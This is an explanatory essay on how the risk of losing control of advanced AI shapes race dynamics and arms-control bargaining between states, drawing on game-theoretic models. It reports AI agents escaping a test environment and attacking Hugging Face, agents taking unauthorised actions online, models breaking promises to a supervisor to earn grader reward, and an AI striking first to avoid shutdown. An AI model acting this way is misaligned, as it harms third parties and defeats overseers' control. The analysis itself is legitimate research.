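# How Advanced AI Could Change International Coordination and Institution-Building

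## Control of powerful AI and why rival states fail to agree

International coordination on AI includes the treaties, informal bargains and shared institutions through which governments and AI developers try to manage the technology together. The two countries leading AI development, the United States and China, are also nuclear-armed rivals, so writers on AI coordination borrow heavily from the study of war and arms control. Much of the debate concerns powerful AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence, meaning systems that far exceed them.

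How powerful AI systems would affect relations between states depends a great deal on how reliably the people running them can direct, correct and stop them. If a system might escape everyone's control, rival governments share a danger, which gives them a reason to agree. Better control weakens that reason, but it may also help agreements hold, because a government can hardly promise how its AI systems will behave if it cannot direct them.

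### Two questions about control

Asking who will control AI assumes that somebody will, and talk of an AI race usually does too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as part of the race narrative. That line holds only if the winner can tell the AI what to do. The paper separates the question of who wins from whether anyone can control the AI. It argues that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could end the anarchy of international politics (the absence of any authority above states) by placing itself at the top. If the superintelligence escapes human control, the AI could end up at the top instead.

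Whether anyone controls a powerful AI and who controls it are separate questions, and together they give four cases. In the first, nobody controls the AI, so it hardly matters which country built it. Rendall and colleagues stress that such an AI need not be hostile to harm people. It could do so as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, for instance by using up resources they need.

In the second case, power concentration, a small group or one state holds most power because it controls the AI. At the extreme, it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning that either the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power.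 A national monopoly could also endanger people inside the winning country by empowering a dictator at home.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would let one nuclear power disarm another. In his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that nuclear powers would stay vulnerable to each other. No state could test a disarming first strike in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random or cut its systems off from networks. Rendall and colleagues reply that Fearon discounts superintelligence partly because people cannot yet conceive of it, and that being hard to conceive of does not make a threat improbable. Nobody can settle this in advance, but the answer may matter less for bargaining than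 what leaders believe. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on their beliefs about a technology, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible.

Several rivals might instead each control powerful AI systems, which is the case closest to present-day politics. Their systems need not be equally powerful, though some analysts expect espionage to erode a leader's advantage.

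The remaining case is control under shared authority. An international agency might regulate superintelligence, or an international monopoly might carry out the most advanced research, as the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans of 1946 proposed for atomic energy. Those plans failed, and Rendall and colleagues expect similar proposals for AI to meet some of the same obstacles. Shared authority also requires that the technology be controllable and that the rivals have already agreed on who may give the orders.

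The cases can occur together, and one can turn into another. One state might control its systems while a rival loses control of its own, and a state that holds a monopoly today could lose control of its systems next year.

### Degrees of losing control

Writers use "loss of control" for very different events. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The stricter definition, from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If a model's off-switch broke but an engineer could still cut the power, the event could meet the first definition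 but would not meet the second.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a scale. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. It compared them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and found three grades:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic threshold at which the US government treats an event as national in scale.
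- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible: humanity becomes extinct.

The scale has no grade that fits an outcome in which people survive but never recover authority over the AI systems that run their economies and armies. This outcome is too permanent for the middle grade and not deadly enough for the top one. Permanence is the important part for states deciding whether to make an agreement. In that sense, loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control, whether or not anyone dies.

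Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which the system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Apollo Research describes an earlier stage, which it calls a state of vulnerability. At this stage, at least one advanced system has, or could obtain, enough capability, resources and permissions that a single trigger could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Developers and governments could create this state by giving capable systems wide permissions in armies or power grids, or a system could expand its own access. Apollo adds that nobody could verify in advance that such a world was completely safe, because years without an accident do not prove that none is coming.

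### How controllable current systems are

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute holds that developers can direct their AI systems well enough to sell them but cannot guarantee what those systems will do. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, the institute also states that alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) is not solved.

Two incidents from the summer illustrate this. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Soon afterwards, AISI ran a security test on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to 吕 (2026) in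 *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' safety filters, so the figure does not indicate how the products that the public uses would behave. On Apollo's scale, both incidents look like deviations, because people discovered them, though late in OpenAI's case, and regained control.

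A laboratory study helps explain why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of control. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores the results. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' wishes behaves identically to one that seeks high scores from the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

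The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the task by breaking the promise. A version from early in training broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

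These models were unfinished, and the main results come from coding tasks. When Højmark and colleagues measured harmless matters of coding style instead of honesty, the grader's influence rose clearly on two of their four main evaluations, and the evidence on the other two was mixed. Still, the study implies that a government that sees an AI system behave well in tests, whether its own system or a rival's, may learn mostly how the system behaves when it expects to be graded.

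### Fearon's bargaining theory of war

Governments have always had to deal with rivals whose behaviour they could not guarantee, and they have often reached agreements anyway. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of when they fail. Both sides know beforehand that war destroys lives and wealth, and they could avoid those losses by agreeing to whatever division of the spoils a war would produce. Fearon therefore sets out to explain why rational leaders ever fight.

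Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides cA and cB, measured as shares of the prize. A can expect p − cA from war, and B can expect 1 − p − cB. Both prefer a peaceful settlement to war whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB, which is called the bargaining range.

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore beats war for both, and the width of that range equals the two reductions added together. If they settle on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, each is 0.1 better off than if they had fought.

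Those costs are measured relative to the stakes. If leaders come to think that whoever wins at AI will control the whole future, the same destruction looks small by comparison. With costs of 0.02 each, the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.62. A deal is still possible, but the negotiators have much less room for error.

The result holds only if leaders do not prefer all-or-nothing gambles and the prize can be divided. It also treats each state as a single decision-maker, which leaves out leaders who profit from wars while others bear the harm. Within those limits, Fearon finds three ways bargaining can fail.

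One reason rival states fail to agree is private information. Suppose A still believes it would win a war with probability 0.6, while B, which has a secret weapon, puts its own chance at 0.7. If each side expects to lose 0.1 by fighting, A will accept no less than 0.5 of the prize and B no less than 0.6. Those demands add up to 1.1, but the whole prize is only 1. Talking may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength and the other knows it. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew far more than Russia did about how good its army had become, but the Russians had no reason to believe a simple announcement, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it.

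AI could make this kind of mistake easier. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, and a secret cyberattack might leave a state weaker than its own leaders realise. Sarah Kreps, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, sees the uncertain period before powerful AI arrives as the main danger, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Her argument depends heavily on transparency, but Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy. If they are right, a faster race would shorten this period but also increase the uncertainty during it.

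Bargaining can also fail because of a commitment problem. A deal that both sides would accept collapses because one side will later gain by breaking it, and no world police force exists to stop it. One simple cause is an advantage in striking first. In the same example, suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks by surprise, but only 0.45 if B does. A will then attack unless it gets at least 0.65, and B will attack if A gets more than 0.55. Both sides would still prefer some settlements to war, but neither can trust the other to keep them. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages this large have caused many wars, and thinks that they more often narrow the range of possible settlements and make other problems worse. He considers a shift in power over time the more important source of commitment problems, because it can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because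 it expects its rival to be stronger later.

The third possible reason states fail to agree is that the stake cannot be divided, as with a throne. Fearon finds this the least convincing of the three, because states can add side payments, link one dispute to another, or even draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did to share out construction contracts. Being first to superintelligence also looks indivisible, but states could divide its benefits and share votes on how to use it. It is harder to ensure that the state holding the system would keep sharing once it no longer had to, which is again a commitment problem.

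A later article, *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but argues that they are not sufficient. Two rivals can have private information and strong incentives to bluff and still stay at peace, so whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. The same limit seems to apply to AI, where the theory can show which conditions make agreement harder but cannot predict when a war will start.

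### Two games

Two small games help show when a promise of restraint will hold. In each game, A and B have agreed to hold back from something, and each side privately decides whether to keep or break the agreement. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating.

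| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A breaks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by breaking the agreement whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps it, and 2 instead of 1 if B breaks it. B faces the same payoffs, so both break the agreement and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

Repeated interaction often makes cooperation possible, because anyone who cheats can expect punishment in the next round. Fearon describes a case in which this fails. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. If one wrongly trusts the other, he dies and cannot retaliate. States would be in much the same position if cheating could give one of them a decisive strategic advantage, because the others could not punish it afterward.

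The coordination game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, swaps the order of the two best outcomes, so each side does best when both keep the agreement.

| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A breaks | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A wants to keep the agreement if B will keep it, and to break it if B will break it. With these numbers, A should keep it if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Reassurance matters a lot in this game, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma A would cheat even if it were certain B would keep the agreement. Fearon thinks that two governments that really faced a coordination game could reach the good outcome with little trouble by talking.

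### What controllability changes in the theory

The first assumption to change in Fearon's model is the value of winning. In the model, the victor chooses its favourite outcome, which is reasonable when the prize is a province but doubtful when it is an AI system that may not obey. In the earlier example, A has a 0.6 chance of victory and war costs each side 0.1. Suppose now that the winner has only an even chance of keeping control of the AI, and gets nothing if control fails. War is then worth 0.2 to A and 0.1 to B. If a settlement would remove the danger, for instance because both sides stop building, A's share can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9. If both go on building and run the same risk in peace, the range is 0.4 to 0.8. With perfect control, it is 0.5 to 0.7, as in the original example. Better control therefore narrows the range of possible agreements in this example but does not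 eliminate it.

Doubt about whether governments can control powerful AI also affects which game they are playing. A government that expects to control the AI it builds may see an advantage in breaking an agreement, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but one that expects to lose control may prefer that everyone hold back. Researchers have used models of an AI race to calculate how strong the fear of losing control must be for a government to prefer this.

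A state may have private information about its own AI systems, and it has the usual reasons to hide it from rivals. But Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that developers themselves may not know why a model behaves well. Ignorance that both sides share is a different problem from private information. In Fearon's theory, rational leaders with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, however poor, and can bargain on that basis. Real leaders may well read the same evidence differently when the technology is this complicated, which would again risk overconfidence on both sides.

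A state's ability to make commitments depends most directly on whether it can control its AI. OpenAI could not have promised in July that its agents would leave Hugging Face alone, because it did not know what they were doing. A government that knew as little about its own systems could breach a treaty without deciding to. With reliable control it could at least keep its word, and Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments. But reliable control would be equally useful for a surprise attack, and a government that had it could usually order its systems to stop complying with a treaty.

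Which state controls the AI also matters. If one state's chance of winning a war rises to 0.95, with costs still at 0.1, its rival can hope for at most 0.15 of the prize, however well the AI obeys. If nobody controls the AI, its actions matter as well as those of states. Rendall and colleagues describe a standoff in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects to be shut down, and both have a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

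Other parts of the theory would hold at any level of control. War would still cost lives and money, states would still have reasons to bluff about their armies, and no authority above them would enforce their promises unless they built one.

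## How the risk of losing control changes the incentive to race

A government deciding whether to race for powerful AI has to weigh what it would gain by coming first against what everyone would lose if nobody could control the AI, and it has to guess what its rival will do. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, began the formal study of this choice with a model in which competing teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, competition makes a disaster more likely, and so can knowing too much about a rival's progress.

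Later researchers find that a country that cares only about itself might prefer to hold back if losing control of AI were bad enough. They disagree about how bad it would have to be, and about whether the country would need its rival to hold back too.

### The chance of doom at which a pause can last

The simplest model comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026. Two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it loses control of its system with probability p, and everyone loses D. Otherwise, the builder gains W and its rival suffers a loss. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and the risk of losing control depends only on the winner's system.

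Suppose the rival pauses. Building is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, while pausing is worth 0, so pausing is better when

p > W/(W + D).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of doom. It falls to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good. Below the threshold, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, they are in a coordination game, where a country still does better by building if its rival builds, because pausing would leave it exposed to the rival's system and give up its own chance of winning.

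The loss from coming second does not appear in the formula, so the post concludes that fear of a rival's victory can never turn the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but the fear does raise the amount of trust a pause needs. Take W = 1, D = 9 and p = 0.2. If the loss from coming second is 1, a country should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If the loss is 5, that figure rises to 71%. A risk above the 10% threshold therefore means that a mutual pause could last once both sides trusted it, but not that they would start one.

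The ratio of D to W is also a matter of judgement, and leaders may not judge it as a philosopher would. For instance, a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning very highly.

### RAND's model and its two games

The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that exactly one of two countries will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which puts less effort into reducing risk. Four quantities matter:

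- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost to each country if either of them accelerates. It covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

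When the rival stays at the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c. Accelerating is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than the gain, the countries are in a coordination game.

Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, so the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of c. The rival's payoffs mirror them.

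| | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline pace, c = 1 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Accelerate, c = 1 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Baseline pace, c = 2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Accelerate, c = 2 | 5.6 | 4 |

With c = 1, accelerating is better for each country whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5 each when they could have had 6. With c = 2, a country does better at the baseline pace if its rival stays there too. But it should stay at that pace only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 1.6/c, which is 80% when c = 2 and 40% when c = 4.

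Governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Meanwhile they collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Let n be the chance that a round ends without AGI. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when it brings in more per round than accelerating alone would, by a margin of at least

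((1 − n)/n) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c).

With c = 1 and n = 0.9, the margin is only about 0.07, so a small advantage in current earnings could keep both countries cautious while AGI looks distant. At n = 0.5, the margin rises to 0.6. But current earnings can also undermine restraint. With c = 2 and n = 0.9, restraint collapses if accelerating alone earns just 0.05 more per round. This seems at least as likely as the case where earnings encourage caution, since a country that develops AI faster may well sell more of it before AGI arrives.

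A threat of retaliation encourages restraint more reliably. Suppose both countries keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good, and suppose that interim returns are the same whatever they do. With c = 1, a country that breaks the deal gains its extra 1.6 only if AGI arrives in that round, but it loses the full 1 either way. Restraint is then the better choice whenever n is above 0.375, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

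This calculation assumes that the rival notices the breach within one round and that the cheater keeps no lead afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops both assumptions in a model of two firms. A firm that can hide its progress for a while builds a lasting lead before its rival responds, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as the delay grows.

### Four possible worlds

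*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a country would sometimes gain by holding back alone, which never happens in RAND's model. This is because the danger in the paper's model depends on which country wins. A country that pauses and wins is certain to have a safe system, while one that races and wins has a safe system with probability s, set at 0.85.

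A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything. (This W is a different quantity from the one in the August post.) C is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win. If country 1 wins with probability q, its expected payoff is

q[s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + (1 − q)[s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C],

where s₁ and s₂ are the two countries' safety levels.

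The chance of winning depends on the leader's advantage in capability, Δ, and on how much luck matters, σ. When both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a country that pauses multiplies the racer's odds by e^b, where b = (1 − s)/σ. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, b is 1.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. Two evenly matched countries each have a 50% chance when they make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to 82%.

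Write P for a country's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Against a rival that pauses, it should also pause if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−b))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

Against a rival that races, it should pause if

C ≥ sW(e^b − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

At parity with W = 1, the thresholds are 0.777 × 0.5/0.15 − 1, or about 1.6, and 0.85 × 3.482 × 0.5/0.15 − 1, or about 8.9. Below 1.6, both countries race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in the coordination game, Trust. Above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where each country pauses whatever the other does.

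Their remaining world, Subversion, requires a gap in capability. If C stays at 2 and only the leader's advantage, Δ, changes, countries at parity are in Trust. With Δ = 0.1, the follower would win 27% of the time if both paused, but racing would raise that to 62%. It would pause only if C were above 2.8, so it races, the leader races in response, and the result is Preemption. With Δ = 0.2, the follower still races, raising its chances from 12% to 38%, but the leader is now far enough ahead to do better by pausing, which is Subversion. At these settings, a modest gap makes a race harder to avoid than exact parity does, although Roussel and colleagues associate Preemption with near-parity.

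Lowering the stakes helps by reducing the thresholds at parity, which fall to 0.8 and 5.9 when W = 0.7. More luck has a similar effect, with thresholds of 0.8 and 2.2 when σ = 0.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But one side always wins in their formula, so σ seems to measure how strongly a small lead or a burst of speed affects the outcome.

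### The double effect of better control

In these models, better control of AI lowers the harm that everyone expects from a race. It also raises the value of winning, because the winner is more likely to get a system it can control. Both effects push countries back towards racing.

RAND's example shows each effect separately. When the shared cost c is 2, mutual restraint is stable. If better control halves that cost to 1, the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The same happens if the cost stays at 2 but the winner can do more with an obedient system, so that A rises from 10 to 14. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, which exceeds the cost.

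The August post's formula suggests that when doom is much worse than winning is good, a lower risk of doom makes building more tempting mainly because there is less to fear. If the value of winning (W) is 1 and the loss from doom (D) is 9, cutting the chance of doom from 20% to 5% raises the value of building alone from −1 to 0.5. The smaller danger accounts for 1.35 of that 1.5 increase, and the better chance of enjoying the prize accounts for the other 0.15.

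Suppose better control cuts the risk from racing from 15% to 5% in the model by Roussel and colleagues. If racing gives the same speed advantage as before, the threshold at parity for sustaining a mutual pause rises from 1.6 to 6.8, and the threshold for pausing alone rises from 8.9 to 32. But the published formula also makes a safer racer slower, so the thresholds become 2.9 and 5.2 instead. A mutual pause is still harder to sustain than at 15% risk, but a very worried country is more willing to pause alone, because racing would gain it less speed.

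Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress can favour restraint, so safety research may still lead to cooperation despite these seemingly discouraging results. In their model, both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced system is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady speed g. The maximum speed of development is 1, and each firm can either race or keep to the threshold.

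Suppose safety advances at rate g, and disaster strikes at a constant rate whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. Let α be how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how much its rival's progress lowers them. Lasting restraint is not stable if the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), and constant racing is not stable if it is above (1 − g)α. Between these cutoffs, either could happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a disaster rate of 0.3 leads to racing. If g is 0.9 instead, the cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same disaster rate rules out constant racing.

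This is because developers lose little by waiting for safety when safety advances almost as fast as development can. Research that makes reckless development less dangerous therefore encourages racing, whereas research that shortens the wait for safe development encourages restraint. A single discovery could easily do both. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

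Governments could also try to shrink the prize for winning. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three AI companies that race both because each wants to win and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. The companies go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human experts in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that suited them all. If a full-speed race has a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The contest's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, it is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe is 25%. This large share is partly a result of how Gan set the strength of the contest, which was chosen so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. Still, the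 simulation suggests that sharing the gains from AI could slow a race even if the risk of losing control does not increase.

### Testing the assumptions

Abraham and colleagues subtract c from both countries' payoffs whenever either accelerates, even if the more cautious country builds the system first. That makes sense for the risk of war, because rushing could provoke a war no matter which country wins the race. It makes less sense for the risk of losing control, because if the cautious country wins, the first system is the safer one.

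Suppose instead that the cost arises only when an accelerated system arrives first. In the example, a country that accelerates alone comes first 70% of the time, so the expected cost is 0.7c. Mutual restraint now needs c to be above 1.6/0.7, or about 2.3, instead of 1.6. But a country can now reduce the danger by staying cautious while its rival races, and it prefers to do so once c is above 1.6/0.3, or about 5.3. An agreement is therefore harder to sustain at moderate levels of fear, but a country that is fearful enough would hold back even without one.

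The pause in Roussel and colleagues' model is also safer than a real one would be. In the model, a country that pauses can still win the race, and its superintelligence is then certain to be safe. This is closer to slow, perfectly careful development than to an agreed halt. If careful development carried a 5% risk and racing kept its speed advantage, the threshold for a stable mutual pause at parity would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. An actual halt would not be perfectly safe either, because existing systems could remain dangerous. Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model both allow for this.

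The three models of countries each have at most two players, and they treat each player as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party is also trying to win the next election, and they expect additional players to make a pause harder to sustain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could compete with the leaders today, but even a handful of serious rivals would matter. In RAND's example with c = 2, a country needs to be 80% confident that nobody else will accelerate. If it is 90% confident about each rival separately, its confidence that none will accelerate is 81% with two rivals, which is enough, but 73% with three, which is not.

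Companies can also race when their country would rather not. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

People also do not always respond to danger as the formulas predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and varied the maximum risk to players who chose unsafe development. Many still chose it when the risk was high, and their position in the race mattered more than the level of risk. This fits the desperate follower in Subversion. But the risk fell on the individual player, whereas loss of control would harm everyone, and no experiment can reproduce stakes of that size.

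### When rivals disagree about the danger

The models of countries also assume that both sides see the same danger. Suppose that in RAND's example one government thinks the shared cost is 2, the other thinks it is 1, and each knows the other's view. The less worried government accelerates whatever the other does. The more worried one then does better by accelerating too, so the less worried government in effect decides for both.

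In Roussel and colleagues' model, a government that was frightened enough might pause anyway, but pausing alone would not reduce the risk much. If two evenly matched countries both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If only one pauses, that chance falls to about 12%, while the pausing country's chance of winning drops from 50% to 18%.

Evidence of danger is therefore most useful if it persuades the less worried side, and publishing it can backfire. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) describes a model in which a laboratory's warning also reveals its progress, which can spur competitors to speed up. In the model, laboratories with valuable leads more often withhold such findings. Voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk of accidents, even though they can make competitors speed up.

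Surveys show that worry about AI is common, at least in the United States. The August post cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would one day destroy humanity. Researchers are worried too. Roussel and colleagues use a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, published in a journal in 2025, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, depending on the question.

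Heads of AI companies have voiced similar concerns. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more. That would reach the August post's threshold if doom were nine times as bad as winning is good. In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported the call. Xi Jinping has also mentioned loss of control in a speech, though it is hard to tell how much this affects Chinese policy.

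Roussel and colleagues conclude from polls, open letters and government action that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and that a moratorium may be closer to being in states' interests than many people assume. Their evidence supports this only weakly. Most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, much of it comes from Western countries, and citizens' fears do not show what value a government would put on C. The surveys also mostly measure how likely people think a disaster is, which the model fixes at 15%, rather than how bad they think it would be. In any case, Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials in a race could accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

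Leaders' statements in favour of slowing down don't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Mutual restraint is better than mutual racing in both, so a leader could sincerely call for it in either. The way to distinguish them would be to see whether a government kept racing when it was confident that its rival had stopped, but no government has yet been in that position.

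### The argument over whether to race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in 2024. He argued that superintelligence would give its owners complete military dominance, and he called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". In October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, made a similar case against a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it would be safe. Roussel and colleagues report that AEI pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, and warned that an American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

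AEI makes a good argument against one country pausing alone. But a country in a coordination game should not pause alone either, so the argument counts against a mutual pause only if China would break it. Alibaba's plans are weak evidence that China would, since they show what a company wants to build when no agreement exists.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argues that this makes racing more dangerous than its supporters think. Rivals might attack before the system was ready. The advantage could be decisive only if capabilities jumped too quickly for others to catch up, which would leave very little time to develop methods of control. If control failed, a system that could defeat the world's strongest armies would also threaten the country that built it. Even if control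 succeeded, the few people in charge could use the system to overthrow democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a coordination game. In their illustration, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine. That requires far less trust than the RAND example does, but they chose the numbers to show the structure of the game, not to estimate real payoffs.

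The conclusion also depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek to survive, not to dominate. This makes W in the August post small, so even a slight chance of doom is enough to make a mutual pause stable. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake would have a larger W, and would have to see a higher chance of doom before a pause became stable.

Caring only about survival does not guarantee restraint either, as one of the paper's examples shows. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. If it cares only about survival, it will build the superintelligence. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% would reverse that decision. The reply to Aschenbrenner is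 therefore stronger against people who want to race because they fear China than against people who want the United States to dominate.

Other researchers still start from the prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a single encounter between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, yet both choose to sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse, but adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma if the payoffs meet certain conditions, including that defecting is the better choice whatever others do. Katzke and Futerman deny that this condition holds. Even if the two camps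 agreed on the math, they could still disagree about how likely loss of control is and how much winning is worth.

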